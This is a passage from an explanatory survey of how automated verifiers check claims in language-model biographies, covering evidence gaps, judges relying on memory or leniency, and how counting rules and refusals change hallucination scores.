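*FactNet* (2026), a large database that links facts to the Wikipedia text behind them, shows a similar imbalance for subjects of every kind, not only people. When a subject had a page in a well-resourced language, automated extraction found at least one piece of evidence for a fact 79% of the time, compared with 36% in low-resource languages. *Locating information gaps and narrative inconsistencies* (2024) found large differences in which biographical facts Wikipedia's language editions covered, with negative facts more likely to be prominent in the Russian edition. Whether an unflattering claim about a person passes might therefore depend on which edition it is checked against.

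Better coverage doesn't remove every error. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) checked generated biographies against their own text. Every claim should then pass, but the scores didn't always reach 100%, so other parts of the pipeline also made mistakes.

### Private people and recent events

Checking claims about a private person is harder still, because much of the evidence may exist only in personal documents. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked claims about herself. She had used OpenAI models to write 366 first-person diary-style entries, each built around a scene from her life. A language model then compared the scenes with her two memoirs, her notes on anecdotes, her other writing and talks, and the results of some targeted web searches.

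The audit cited no independent source for 114 scenes (31.1%). For the other scenes, the memoirs and notes accounted for over 80% of the checking, while web pages contributed fewer than ten citations. Since one memoir was still a manuscript, an ordinary search would have missed much of this evidence. Renze points out that a scene without evidence may still have happened. Only 19 scenes contradicted the record.

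Renze was both the auditor and the only subject of this audit, and a language model assigned most of the labels. Renze is also a professional author with a public career, so a verifier would probably find less evidence about most people. For a private individual with no memoir, it might find little more than a few social media profiles.

Fact-checkers can have trouble with recent events even when the person is well known. FActScore's copy of Wikipedia dates from April 2023, so it can't confirm that somebody took office in 2024. A live search can, if newer pages rank above older ones naming the previous office-holder. Common test sets tend to avoid this problem. Shafayat and colleagues chose countries' leaders from 2015 for one of their tests, partly to make sure there would be enough about them online.

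Some newer systems search only when the judge is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use questions with known answers to set how confident a judge must be to answer from memory. If the judge is less confident than that, it searches the web, and it gives no verdict if it is still unsure. With a target error rate of 20%, one judge skipped the search for about 45% of the questions in a general trivia test.

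That saves money, but the guarantee on errors applies only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. A judge may be very confident about who runs a company because the same person ran it for ten years, and it would then skip the search that could reveal last month's replacement. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that judges may lack knowledge of recent events and rare subjects, but their tests used general questions rather than biographies.

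### When the evidence repeats the mistake

An automated fact-checker can pass a false claim because its source contains the same mistake. PerplexityAI wrote that the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala had won various awards for a debut director for the film *Kick*. Wikipedia's text made the same claim in almost the same words and cited a news article that didn't support it. A table on Wikipedia correctly listed only one award. Min and colleagues' annotators marked the claim as unsupported, but a verifier that retrieved the sentence without the table would probably have passed it.

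This can happen more easily on the open web. Suppose a language model makes up the claim that Edda Karrolin won the Halden Prize, a website publishes it, and five other sites copy it. A search could then return six pages that appear to confirm the prize but all repeat the same mistake. Renze avoided this kind of circular evidence by checking claims against material that excluded the generated entries, a shorter edition based on them, and backups of her ChatGPT conversations. A web-search verifier would need to know where each page's information came from to do the same.

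Kim and colleagues measured how often wider evidence led the judge to accept false claims, though they didn't trace copied errors. The judge used Google in one setup, and in another it received Wikipedia passages and unchecked background text that GPT-4 had written for each claim. These error rates for Gemini Pro's biographies are calculated from the shares of correct and incorrect verdicts in their results.

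| Language | Evidence | False alarm rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8 Wikipedia passages | 27% | 18% |
| Spanish | Google | 11% | 45% |
| Spanish | Wikipedia and GPT-4 text | 12% | 33% |
| Arabic | 8 Wikipedia passages | 25% | 15% |
| Arabic | Google | 12% | 37% |
| Arabic | Wikipedia and GPT-4 text | 16% | 18% |
| Bengali | 8 Wikipedia passages | 47% | 3% |
| Bengali | Google | 12% | 19% |
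| Bengali | Wikipedia and GPT-4 text | 29% | 7% |

Using Google instead of Wikipedia greatly reduced false alarms in all three languages, but the judge also accepted many more false claims. Overall accuracy still improved because most of the claims were true. Someone looking for false statements about a particular person might still prefer the Wikipedia version, particularly in Spanish, where the judge accepted almost half of the false claims when it used Google. The results don't show why it accepted more false claims with Google. Some pages may have contained the same errors, or the judge may have misread snippets or used evidence about someone else.

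The GPT-4 text tests machine-written evidence more directly. It also increased false acceptances, though less than Google did for these biographies. The judge did worse when GPT-4 supplied evidence about its own Spanish biographies, accepting nearly four in five false claims, compared with about three in ten using Wikipedia alone. Fewer than 3% of the claims in those biographies were false, so the rates rest on few cases, but they are what one would expect if GPT-4 sometimes repeated its own mistakes as evidence.

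## Judging a claim against the evidence

After the search returns passages, the judge decides whether they support the claim. The answer can depend on a single word. PerplexityAI wrote that Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to his Wikipedia page he was Pitcher of the Week. It also wrote that James II was the grandfather of the British politician William Waldegrave. Wikipedia's sentence about the Waldegrave family title does mention James II as a grandfather, but of the first Earl Waldegrave, an ambassador. A judge that only matched words would probably have accepted this claim. Annotators for Min and colleagues marked both claims as unsupported.

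### Reading off the verdict

Because FActScore records only whether "True" or "False" is more likely, a probability of 0.51 for "True" produces the same verdict as 0.99. Badshah and colleagues, whose verifier searches the web only when the judge is unsure, use the probability to calculate an uncertainty score:

$$U=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "True" and $1-p$ the probability of "False". The score is about 0.69 when the judge is evenly split and 0.06 when one answer has a probability of 0.99, but the judge can be wrong even when the score is low.

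If a model returns only text, the program has to find the verdict in that text, and sometimes it fails. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to mark feedback on students' computer programs in a structured format. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing because parts of the answers were absent or didn't match the feedback. Simple repairs, such as treating "incorrect" as "invalid", reduced this to 3.5%. A fact-checker that counts a missing verdict as an unsupported claim would lower the subject model's score because of the judge's formatting.

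The form of the question also affects accuracy. A verifier can ask "True or False?" about a claim, or it can turn the claim into a question, answer it from the passages and compare the two answers. Min and colleagues tried the second method on the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect. The program generated the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?", with "Architect" as the expected answer, and got "Vice President" from the passages. He was both, but the answers didn't match, so the program marked a correct claim as unsupported. On a scale where 100 is perfect, this method scored 47 to 65 for classifying individual claims, depending on the subject model, while asking "True or False?" scored 69 to 79.

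Even the order of the passages can change a verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to judge 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The claims covered many subjects, not only people. The model judged each claim five times, with the same passages in a different order each time, and gave the same verdict all five times for only 200 claims. Taking the majority verdict increased the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196.

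### A name and a nationality

One of the claims in the FActScore tests was that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. His Wikipedia page describes him as a Canadian architect and manager. A judge that received only the claim accepted it, and so did a judge that received passages from his page. A third method, which compares a claim with several other answers from the subject model, accepted it too. Min and colleagues attribute these errors to a strong association between names and nationalities in the language models.

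This kind of mistake is a particular problem in a fact-checker because the subject model may make it too. If both models associate the name Oboh with Nigeria, the subject model is likely to write the false claim and the fact-checker is likely to accept it. The fact-checker would then accept more false claims about people whose names suggest a country other than the one where they hold citizenship than about other people.

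Oboh is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Researchers could measure that by changing only the name, in both the claim and the passage. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments in this section did so, so they don't show whether newer judges still make this mistake.

### Requiring a second method to agree

The method that rejected the claim about Oboh's nationality hides each word of the claim in turn instead of asking a question. A separate language model then estimates how likely the hidden word is, drawing on passages from the knowledge source. When the hidden word is "Nigerian", a passage that describes Oboh as Canadian makes it unlikely. The program averages the probabilities and passes the claim if the average is above a threshold, which Min and colleagues set at 0.3.

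To reduce false acceptances, they combined this with the ordinary judge and passed a claim only if both methods accepted it. ChatGPT was the best judge they tested on individual claims, but most of its errors were passing unsupported claims, which made its overall scores too high. Inst-LLaMA, a much smaller open model, overestimated scores even more, rating ChatGPT's biographies 17 points too high.

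With the second method added, Inst-LLaMA's score for ChatGPT came within half a point of the human one. But its score for PerplexityAI, which had been almost exactly right, fell to about 10 points too low. The second method can only turn passes into rejections, and most of PerplexityAI's claims were true, so there were fewer false claims to catch and more true ones to reject by mistake. With ChatGPT as judge, the combined method also scored InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, about 5 points too low.

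The extra check's effect on individual claims also depended on which model was the judge. Inst-LLaMA's score for finding unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies rose from 62 to 71 out of 100, while ChatGPT's score for judging the same biographies fell from 80 to 78. Min and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was less prone to errors caused by its own assumptions or by distracting passages, so the check had less room to improve its score.

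### Does the judge answer from memory?

Judges may wrongly accept claims because they rely on what they learned in training rather than on the evidence. What they learned can be unreliable. When ChatGPT judged claims from its own biographies without any passages, it passed 90% of them, while human annotators found support for 58%. It must therefore have accepted at least about three quarters of the claims that the annotators counted as errors.

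Search results make a judge much more accurate. Badshah and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether its own answers to a set of trivia questions were correct. Its verdicts were right 44% of the time without search and 88% of the time with three search results. When it judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, its accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. Asking a judge to reconsider its verdict without new evidence made little difference. On a harder set of questions, with a target error rate of 20%, their system could accept 5% of the judge's initial verdicts, 7% after the judge reconsidered them, and 74% when it had search results.

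These results show that judges use evidence when they have it, but not what judges do when the passages don't settle the claim. A judge that relies only on the evidence should then answer that there isn't enough information. Researchers have tested whether judges do this by taking the evidence away.

Pavlíček and colleagues prepared two packets of passages for each of their 300 claims. One contained the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected, mixed with passages written for other claims. The other was the same size but contained only passages written for other claims, chosen because they used similar words. The judges could answer supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence, and they couldn't search for anything else.

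With the evidence withheld, Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims (14%), and the larger Qwen 3.5 27B did so on 21 (7%). The smaller model matched the fact-checkers' verdicts on 27 of its 43 claims, and the larger one on 17 of its 21. The researchers don't treat all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may have learned the correct answer in training, or a passage written for another claim may have been relevant.

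The verdicts also leaned towards rejection. Of the smaller model's 43 verdicts, 32 were refutations, so a judge that answers from memory doesn't always make the subject model look more accurate. Professional fact-checkers had chosen to investigate these claims, so many had probably received some publicity. A judge can recall much less about an obscure architect such as Edda Karrolin, so its guesses are more likely to be wrong.

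Requiring a quotation didn't solve the problem. In a more elaborate procedure, Pavlíček and colleagues had two models quote evidence for or against a claim and a third check what each quotation showed. With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, the procedure still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims without the proper evidence. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365, which the models took as evidence that the claim came from a prank site. The quotation was genuine but irrelevant. When the same model judged this claim on its own, it gave no verdict.

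In another experiment, Deng, Cao and colleagues (*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, 2026) asked judges to list the sentences that supported each verdict. They then deleted those sentences and asked again with what was left, repeating this for several rounds. In one example, after the researchers deleted a sentence supporting the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the judge kept its verdict and cited a different sentence, which didn't support the claim.

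They measure the immediate effect of removing the evidence as

$$\text{IS}=1-\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the judge's accuracy with all the evidence and $a_1$ is its accuracy, measured against the original labels, after the first deletion. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on 80% of claims and still gives it on 60% after losing the sentences it cited. The score is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A judge that switched to "not enough information" every time would score 100%.

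Deng and colleagues conclude that the judges relied more on memory than on the evidence provided. The deletions alone can't establish that, because a document may state the same fact twice and a judge may cite only one of the sentences. The researchers acknowledge that evidence labels in such datasets are often incomplete. They also compared activity inside a model when it judged claims with and without evidence. Most of the parts active in one case were also active in the other, though some were active in only one. This overlap is consistent with memory playing a role, but it doesn't show how much memory affects the verdicts.

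Researchers have proposed making a judge rely more on the evidence by training it on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the answer. They report that this made verdicts on four fact-checking datasets depend more on the evidence than ordinary training did.

Judges rely on memory partly because of their instructions. Badshah and colleagues tell the judge to use its "best judgment" when the search results are inconclusive. FActScore allows only two answers, and its question is whether the claim is true rather than whether the passages support it. A judge that finds nothing about an award in the five passages may answer "True" because the award sounds plausible. Allowing a verdict of "insufficient" at least gives the judge an alternative to guessing.

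### Claims that the evidence never mentions

Judges with a third option still pass many unsupported claims. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven language models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each judge received the full text of the decision, so no evidence was lost in retrieval. The researchers generated false claims by changing details of true ones, and unsupported claims by adding plausible details that the decision didn't contain.

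| Judge | Passed claims absent from the text | Passed claims contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.8% | 4.4% |
| All seven | 15.4% | 4.3% |

Every judge passed claims that were absent from the evidence more often than claims that the evidence contradicted, although the difference was very small for Gemini 3 Flash. Llama accounts for much of the average pass rate for absent claims, which drops to about 10% without it.

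The claims were about court decisions, but an invented detail in a biography presents a similar problem. If Karrolin's page lists her birthplace and her buildings but no teaching post, the claim that she taught in Oslo doesn't contradict the page, so the judge has to detect that the information is missing. Mistakes about who did something were also harder to judge than some others. The judges gave the right verdict on 97% of claims that changed the conditions of a ruling, 91% of those that swapped a name or other specific reference for another in the same decision, and 86% of those that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or a dissenting judge's view to the majority.

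Demir and Canbaz found signs that automated judges relied on memory when checking the hardest claims. One decision referred only to a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, while the claim described the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section does cover that crime, but the decision didn't say so, and at least six of the seven judges wrongly passed the claim. Passing it is an error on a benchmark that tests whether a text supports a claim, but not for somebody who only wants to know whether the claim is true. A score based on such verdicts mixes the two questions.

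Jain and colleagues found a much stronger tendency to approve, which they call agreeableness. They had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most judges recognised over 96% of the comments that human experts had labelled valid, but typically under 25% of those labelled invalid.

High overall accuracy can hide such a weakness. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approved every comment would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Similarly, when a very accurate model writes the biographies, a judge can agree with humans on most claims even if it misses nearly all of the false ones.

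The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which correctly labelled 53.5% of the invalid comments but only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. Combining the judges helped a little. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting every comment that at least four of the 14 judges marked invalid raised that to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid ones.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to biographies. To assess a comment, a judge had to work out what the student intended, what the program did and whether the suggested correction would work. Checking a birthplace against a passage is much simpler. Jain and colleagues leave other subjects to future research. The judges in the legal test, which were given the relevant text, approved far fewer bad claims. Still, the two studies suggest that judges are better at confirming good statements than at noticing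 what is wrong with bad ones, and that the difference grows when the task requires more reasoning.

### Judges that demand too much

A judge can also reject a claim that most people would accept. Pavlíček and colleagues used a claim that two named men had received eight-month prison sentences after throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage described the attack and the sentences but called the men only "the pair". Qwen 3.5 9B treated the missing names as a minor gap and accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered that there wasn't enough information.

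The larger Qwen model gave this answer for 59 of the 105 claims that the fact-checkers had marked as supported, even though it had their evidence. The table shows how the four judges' answers differed.

| Judge | Supported claims recognised, out of 105 | Claims given a definite verdict, out of 300 | Definite verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 146 | 81% |
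| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 79 | 72% |

The larger Qwen model was slightly more accurate than the smaller one when it reached a verdict, but it reached one much less often. It also gave fewer verdicts when the evidence was missing. This greater tendency to abstain reduced unsupported verdicts but increased false alarms. For the same text, a verifier that counts "not enough information" as an error would report a higher hallucination rate with the larger model as judge.

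The setup may explain some of this. The researchers developed their instructions using the smaller Qwen model. The instructions required evidence for the whole claim, and the larger model followed them more literally, so different instructions might have made it less strict. All the models also ran in a compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Strictness has some merit when a claim accuses someone of a crime. The passage about the attack didn't identify the two men, and a verifier that fills in missing names could attach a conviction to the wrong person. But the same strictness would only cause a false alarm for a claim that a novelist published her second book in the spring, when the evidence gives the month as April.

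Human annotators disagree about where to draw this line too. Min and colleagues found that 16% of the disagreements they examined between their annotators concerned information that the source strongly implied but didn't state, and another 11% depended on how strictly the annotators read the claim. One example was the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut for England in March 2018. His page said that he joined the squad on 16 March and made his debut in the second Test in Christchurch, but it didn't give the date of that match. An annotator could reasonably accept or reject the month. So some verdicts look too strict only because the annotator who supplied the "correct" label was more lenient than another would have been.

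Recent commercial models also differ in how strictly they judge claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to medical, economic and general questions. Each claim cited a YouTube video. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, given the same instructions, checked each claim against the video's transcript, title and description. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the model. The researchers attribute the spread mainly to GPT-5.2, which more readily marked claims as overstated.

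Two human annotators labelled about 100 claims each for comparison with the judges. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator considered supported. Grok mostly erred the other way, missing 14 claims that this annotator considered unsupported and flagging 6 considered supported. Compared with the second annotator, GPT-5.2 missed only one of 46 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged few supported ones. Whether GPT-5.2 seems too strict therefore depends partly on which annotator it is compared with. These results don't support the idea that newer judges all err in the same direction.

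### Judging text from the same model family

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 used o3 to judge biographies written by o3 itself and by other OpenAI models. This would be a problem if judges were more lenient towards text from their own family, meaning models from the same developer that share a design or training data.

A judge model might favor the subject model's claims for two reasons. It might score text higher when the text resembles its own writing. Splitting a biography into short, plain claims removes much of its style, which should reduce this effect. The judge might also have learned the same errors as the subject model, and splitting doesn't help with that. If both models learned the same wrong birth year for someone, the judge may accept it whenever the evidence is missing or unclear.

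Research on other tasks gives some reason for concern. Pavlíček and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In one, language models preferred summaries they had written themselves. In the other, judges gave a model higher scores the more its mistakes resembled their own, especially when the judges were small. Neither result comes from checking claims about a person against evidence.

Fact-checking offers only indirect and inconclusive evidence on whether a model favors its own text. When ChatGPT judged claims without any passages, it accepted most of the errors in its own biographies. But it did much the same with InstructGPT's, so the cause could be a preference for its own text, a general tendency to accept plausible claims, or beliefs that the two OpenAI models shared.

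In the multilingual tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini Pro judged its own biographies and GPT-4's. With Spanish Wikipedia passages as evidence, it accepted a smaller share of the false claims in its own biographies than in GPT-4's. A preference for its own text would produce the opposite result, but the figure for GPT-4 is based on very few false claims.

The audit of video citations included a newer pair from one family, with Gemini 3 Flash judging text by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that the second annotator identified, while Grok missed seven. The sampling method weakens this result as evidence against leniency. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had used Gemini's own verdicts to balance the samples between supported and unsupported claims, so claims that Gemini had flagged were far more common in the sample than in the full set, and claims it had missed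 were less likely to be included.

The legal test has a similar weakness. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the seven judges, but it may have had an advantage because Demir and Canbaz had also used it to extract the real examples on which they modelled their artificial claims.

Researchers could test directly whether each judge accepts more false claims from its own family than from others by using judges and subject models from several families, with the same passages and human labels for every claim. Comparing overall scores wouldn't be enough, because one judge may accept too many false claims from every model, and one subject model may make fewer mistakes.

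Using a judge from another developer avoids the most obvious conflict, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests with the full evidence, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115. After adjusting for each judge's accuracy, the researchers found that the mistakes of these two models from different companies were more alike than those of the two Qwen models.

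## Turning verdicts into a score

Even if a verifier makes no mistakes, researchers must decide how to score the claims it marks as insufficient. Suppose a longer biography of Edda Karrolin contains 30 claims, and the verifier marks 21 as supported, 3 as refuted and 6 as insufficient.

| Treatment of the 6 insufficient claims | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | (3 + 6)/30 | 30% |
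| Count as correct | 3/30 | 10% |
| Leave out | 3/24 | 12.5% |

The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose another model's biography of Karrolin has 24 supported claims, 5 refuted and 1 insufficient. If insufficient claims count as errors, its hallucination rate is 20%, better than the first model's 30%. Under the other two rules, its rate is about 17%, worse than the first model's 10% or 12.5%. The ranking changes because the second model has more refuted claims but fewer that the verifier couldn't settle.

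### How often an unsettled claim is false

Let $s$, $r$ and $u$ be the numbers of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, and let $q$ be the share of insufficient claims that are actually false. If all the supported and refuted verdicts are right, the share of false claims in the biography is

$$H=\frac{r+qu}{s+r+u}$$

Counting insufficient claims as errors sets $q$ to 1, and counting them as correct sets it to 0. Leaving them out gives the same result as setting $q$ to $r/(s+r)$, which assumes that insufficient claims are false at the same rate as the claims the verifier could settle. For Karrolin, that rate is 12.5%.

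That assumption is doubtful when a model makes things up, because usually no page mentions an invented award. In the earlier example of an actor's biography, 95% of claims about unlisted films were false, compared with 59% of claims about unmentioned donations. If Karrolin's six insufficient claims were false as often as the film claims, about 29% of her biography would be false, or about 22% at the rate for donation claims.

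$q$ can be close to zero when the source is thin, so no single rule is right for every person and every source. Kim and colleagues' results imply that about 94% of GPT-4's Bengali claims that had no support on a single Wikipedia page had support elsewhere on the internet.

### The rules that researchers use

FActScore has only two outcomes, so it counts any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support as an error. The main argument for this rule is that sources often contain nothing that contradicts a false claim, such as the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*. There is also some evidence for the rule, because when Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, they found support for only three.

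Saeed and Razniewski use three verdicts for the encyclopedia articles in LLMpedia, because they want to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't cover. A lack of evidence should therefore lead to a verdict of insufficient, not refuted. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 has a similar third verdict, "unsure". LLMpedia's scores include both of these:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{s}{s+r}\qquad\qquad\text{True rate}=\frac{s}{s+r+u}$$

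In articles GPT-5 mini wrote about subjects with a Wikipedia page, including many that aren't people, the judge marked 68.4% of claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as insufficient. The hallucination rate is therefore about 32% if both refuted and insufficient claims count as hallucinations, 1.2% if only refuted claims count, and 1.7% if insufficient claims are also left out of the total.

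Saeed and Razniewski emphasise the true rate of 68.4%, which is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They attribute the gap mainly to claims that the judge couldn't verify. But every exam question has a known answer, so no response can be marked insufficient. If only refuted claims counted as errors, the articles would score almost 99%, well above the exam result.

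The counting rule also affected how LLMpedia was built. In a trial with 500 articles, the model first drafted a fact sheet and stated how confident it was about each subject it linked to. This raised the true rate from 89.5% to 93.7%, but precision only from 94.7% to 96.3%. Much of the improvement came from a drop in insufficient claims, from 6.0% to 2.9%, and precision leaves those out. LLMpedia rejected the method, noting that it cost about a third more for 1.6 points of precision.

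Using three verdicts also creates a new kind of error. A human annotator reviewed 99 of LLMpedia's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and considered only 24 of the claims refuted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations were wrong by the annotator's standard. If the judge confuses refuted claims with insufficient ones, precision changes but the true rate doesn't, because neither kind counts as supported.

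A stricter standard of proof makes sense when researchers need a collection of false statements rather than a rate. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied whether models learn false statements from their own reasoning about trivia questions. GPT-4.1 mini picked three suspect statements from a model's reasoning and checked each with a web search, and the researchers kept one that the search had shown to be false. One of the researchers then reviewed 200 statements labelled false and found that 98% were false.

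That result doesn't show how many false statements the search missed. A checker that applied the same standard to biographies would rarely flag a true claim, but it could miss many invented awards.

### Is it false, or was there no ground to say it?

To measure how often a model says false things, researchers should count refuted claims as errors and report insufficient claims separately. Counting insufficient claims as correct would credit the model for statements nobody has confirmed.

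To measure how often a model makes claims without grounds, evaluators should count claims with insufficient evidence as errors, along with refuted ones. This rule is better for accusations. If a model makes up a fraud conviction for Karrolin, a search probably won't find a page stating that she was never convicted, so a rate based only on refuted claims would leave the accusation out.

The stricter rule still measures only whether the verifier's source contains grounds for a claim, not whether the model had any.

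### When correct details count as hallucinations

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how much the choice between these two questions matters. They used general-knowledge questions instead of biographies. Each question came with one or more short reference answers, and each label applied to a whole answer rather than a single claim. They compared two definitions of a hallucination, where $c$ is a claim in answer $a$ and $R$ is the reference:

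$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbb{I}\,[\,\exists\,c\in a:\ R\text{ does not support }c\,]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbb{I}\,[\,\exists\,c\in a:\ R\text{ contradicts }c\ \text{ or }\ c\text{ is a specific false detail}\,]$$

Suppose the question is where Karrolin was born, the reference is "Bergen", and the model answers "Bergen, on the west coast of Norway". This answer is a hallucination under the first definition because the reference doesn't mention the coast, but it is correct under the second because the extra detail is true.

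The researchers took 300 questions from three standard datasets and collected 900 answers from three small open models. One annotator labelled every answer using the second definition and could search the web when the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them.

GPT-5 mini then judged the same 900 answers under both definitions. The researchers wrote a short prompt and a step-by-step prompt for each definition, since one prompt might work better only because it was more detailed. These hallucination rates are calculated from their error counts.

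| Definition in the prompt | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim the reference doesn't support | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Only contradictions and false details | 43.8% | 44.1% |

The human annotator's rate was 44.6%. Changing the definition shifted the judge's rate by about 30 points, while changing the prompt length had much less effect. With the short prompts, the second definition reduced the number of correct answers the judge flagged from 266 to 60, but raised the number of hallucinated answers the judge missed from 13 to 67.

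To test whether extra details were causing the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues removed those details from a set of answers and compared the judge's verdicts before and after. The judge's instructions were still to flag anything the reference didn't support. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged (the false-positive rate) fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The judge stopped flagging 45 correct answers and began flagging four others.

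These figures imply that the test included 138 correct answers, with 73 flagged before the change and 32 after. Because the test compared two versions of the same answers, easier questions can't explain the drop. Extra details seem to have caused most of the false alarms.

Judges also differed in how they applied the same instructions. With the prompt based on the reference alone, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 17%. With the prompt based on factual correctness, the rates were much closer, at 15% and 11%. The researchers didn't establish why the two models differed so much on the first prompt. A paper that states its counting rule but not its judge therefore omits information readers need to interpret its score.

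The effect is probably smaller for biographies of well-documented people, because a Wikipedia article contains far more than a reference answer of a few words. Someone with a two-sentence article is in much the same position as the people and places in these questions. Valjakka and colleagues also note that the first definition is often right when a model has to summarise a document or answer from it. In that case, adding a true fact from elsewhere still departs from the task.

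### A wrong birth year and an invented conviction

All these rules give a wrong birth year the same weight as an invented criminal conviction. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't show how serious an error is. Core, the filter against padding, weights claims, but not by how much harm they could do.

One solution is to make major errors count for more. If a biography has $N$ claims, with $m$ minor errors and $M$ major ones, a weighted error score could be

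$$E=\frac{m+\lambda M}{N}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of minor errors that equal one major error. Suppose one 30-claim biography of Karrolin gets three dates wrong, while another contains a single error, an invented fraud conviction. With equal weights, the first scores 10% and the second about 3%. If a major error counts ten times as much, the second rises to 33%. The order changes once $\lambda$ exceeds 3, and no amount of data can show what $\lambda$ should be. The result is also no longer a percentage of claims, so readers may find it harder to interpret.

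Researchers can avoid choosing a weight by reporting major errors separately, for example as the share of biographies that contain at least one. Suppose 1 claim in 500 is a major error and each biography has 30 claims. If the errors are independent, the share of biographies with a major error is $1-0.998^{30}$, or about 6%. Even this low rate per claim would mean a seriously false biography for about one person in 17.

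Either score needs a definition of a major error that a judge can apply consistently. A list of subjects such as crime, professional misconduct and illness would be a start, but it would miss some cases. Even a wrong date can be serious if it puts somebody in charge of a company during a scandal. Researchers could also use severity to decide how to score claims that lack sufficient evidence, counting accusations as errors and reporting the rest separately.

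### Refusals and short answers

A model can improve its precision by declining to write about people it has little information on. Suppose a test covers 50 well-known people and 50 obscure ones, and a model's precision is 90% for the first group and 30% for the second. If it writes about everyone, its FActScore is 60%. If it declines to write about the obscure people, the score rises to 90%, because FActScore leaves out prompts that the model doesn't answer. The model makes fewer false claims, which is a benefit, but its biographies of well-known people are no more accurate.

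Valjakka and colleagues count refusals as responses without hallucinations, since "I am not sure" asserts nothing false. If a model answers 50 of 100 prompts, refuses the rest, and hallucinates in 10 of its answers, its rate is 10% by this method and 20% if refusals are left out. Under their rule, human annotators also accept vague answers unless they contradict the reference or include a false detail. A model could therefore lower its rate by writing that Karrolin was born "in the twentieth century" instead of giving a year.

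Two versions of the same model may also decline different numbers of prompts. Atmakuru and Goyal gave models multiple-choice questions whose options included "None of the above" and a false statement from the models' own earlier reasoning. After training that rewarded the reasoning containing the false statement, the rate at which the models chose "None of the above" fell by about 7 percentage points on average. If a new version answers more prompts about obscure people, its precision may fall even if it is just as accurate about everyone the old version covered. Publishing the share of prompts answered would help readers spot this.

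Shorter biographies can also raise precision. Suppose the first 10 claims in a biography cover basic facts and 9 are true, while only 12 of the next 20 are true. The full text has a precision of 70%. If the model stops after the first 10 claims, precision rises to 90%, but the reader gets 9 true facts instead of 21. Reporting the number of supported claims alongside the percentage makes this difference visible.

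A verifier can also check only part of a long text. LLMpedia's judge extracts at most 10 claims from each article, so most of a long article may go unchecked. If the judge tends to pick central facts, which are usually easier to find in other sources, the article's score will be too high.

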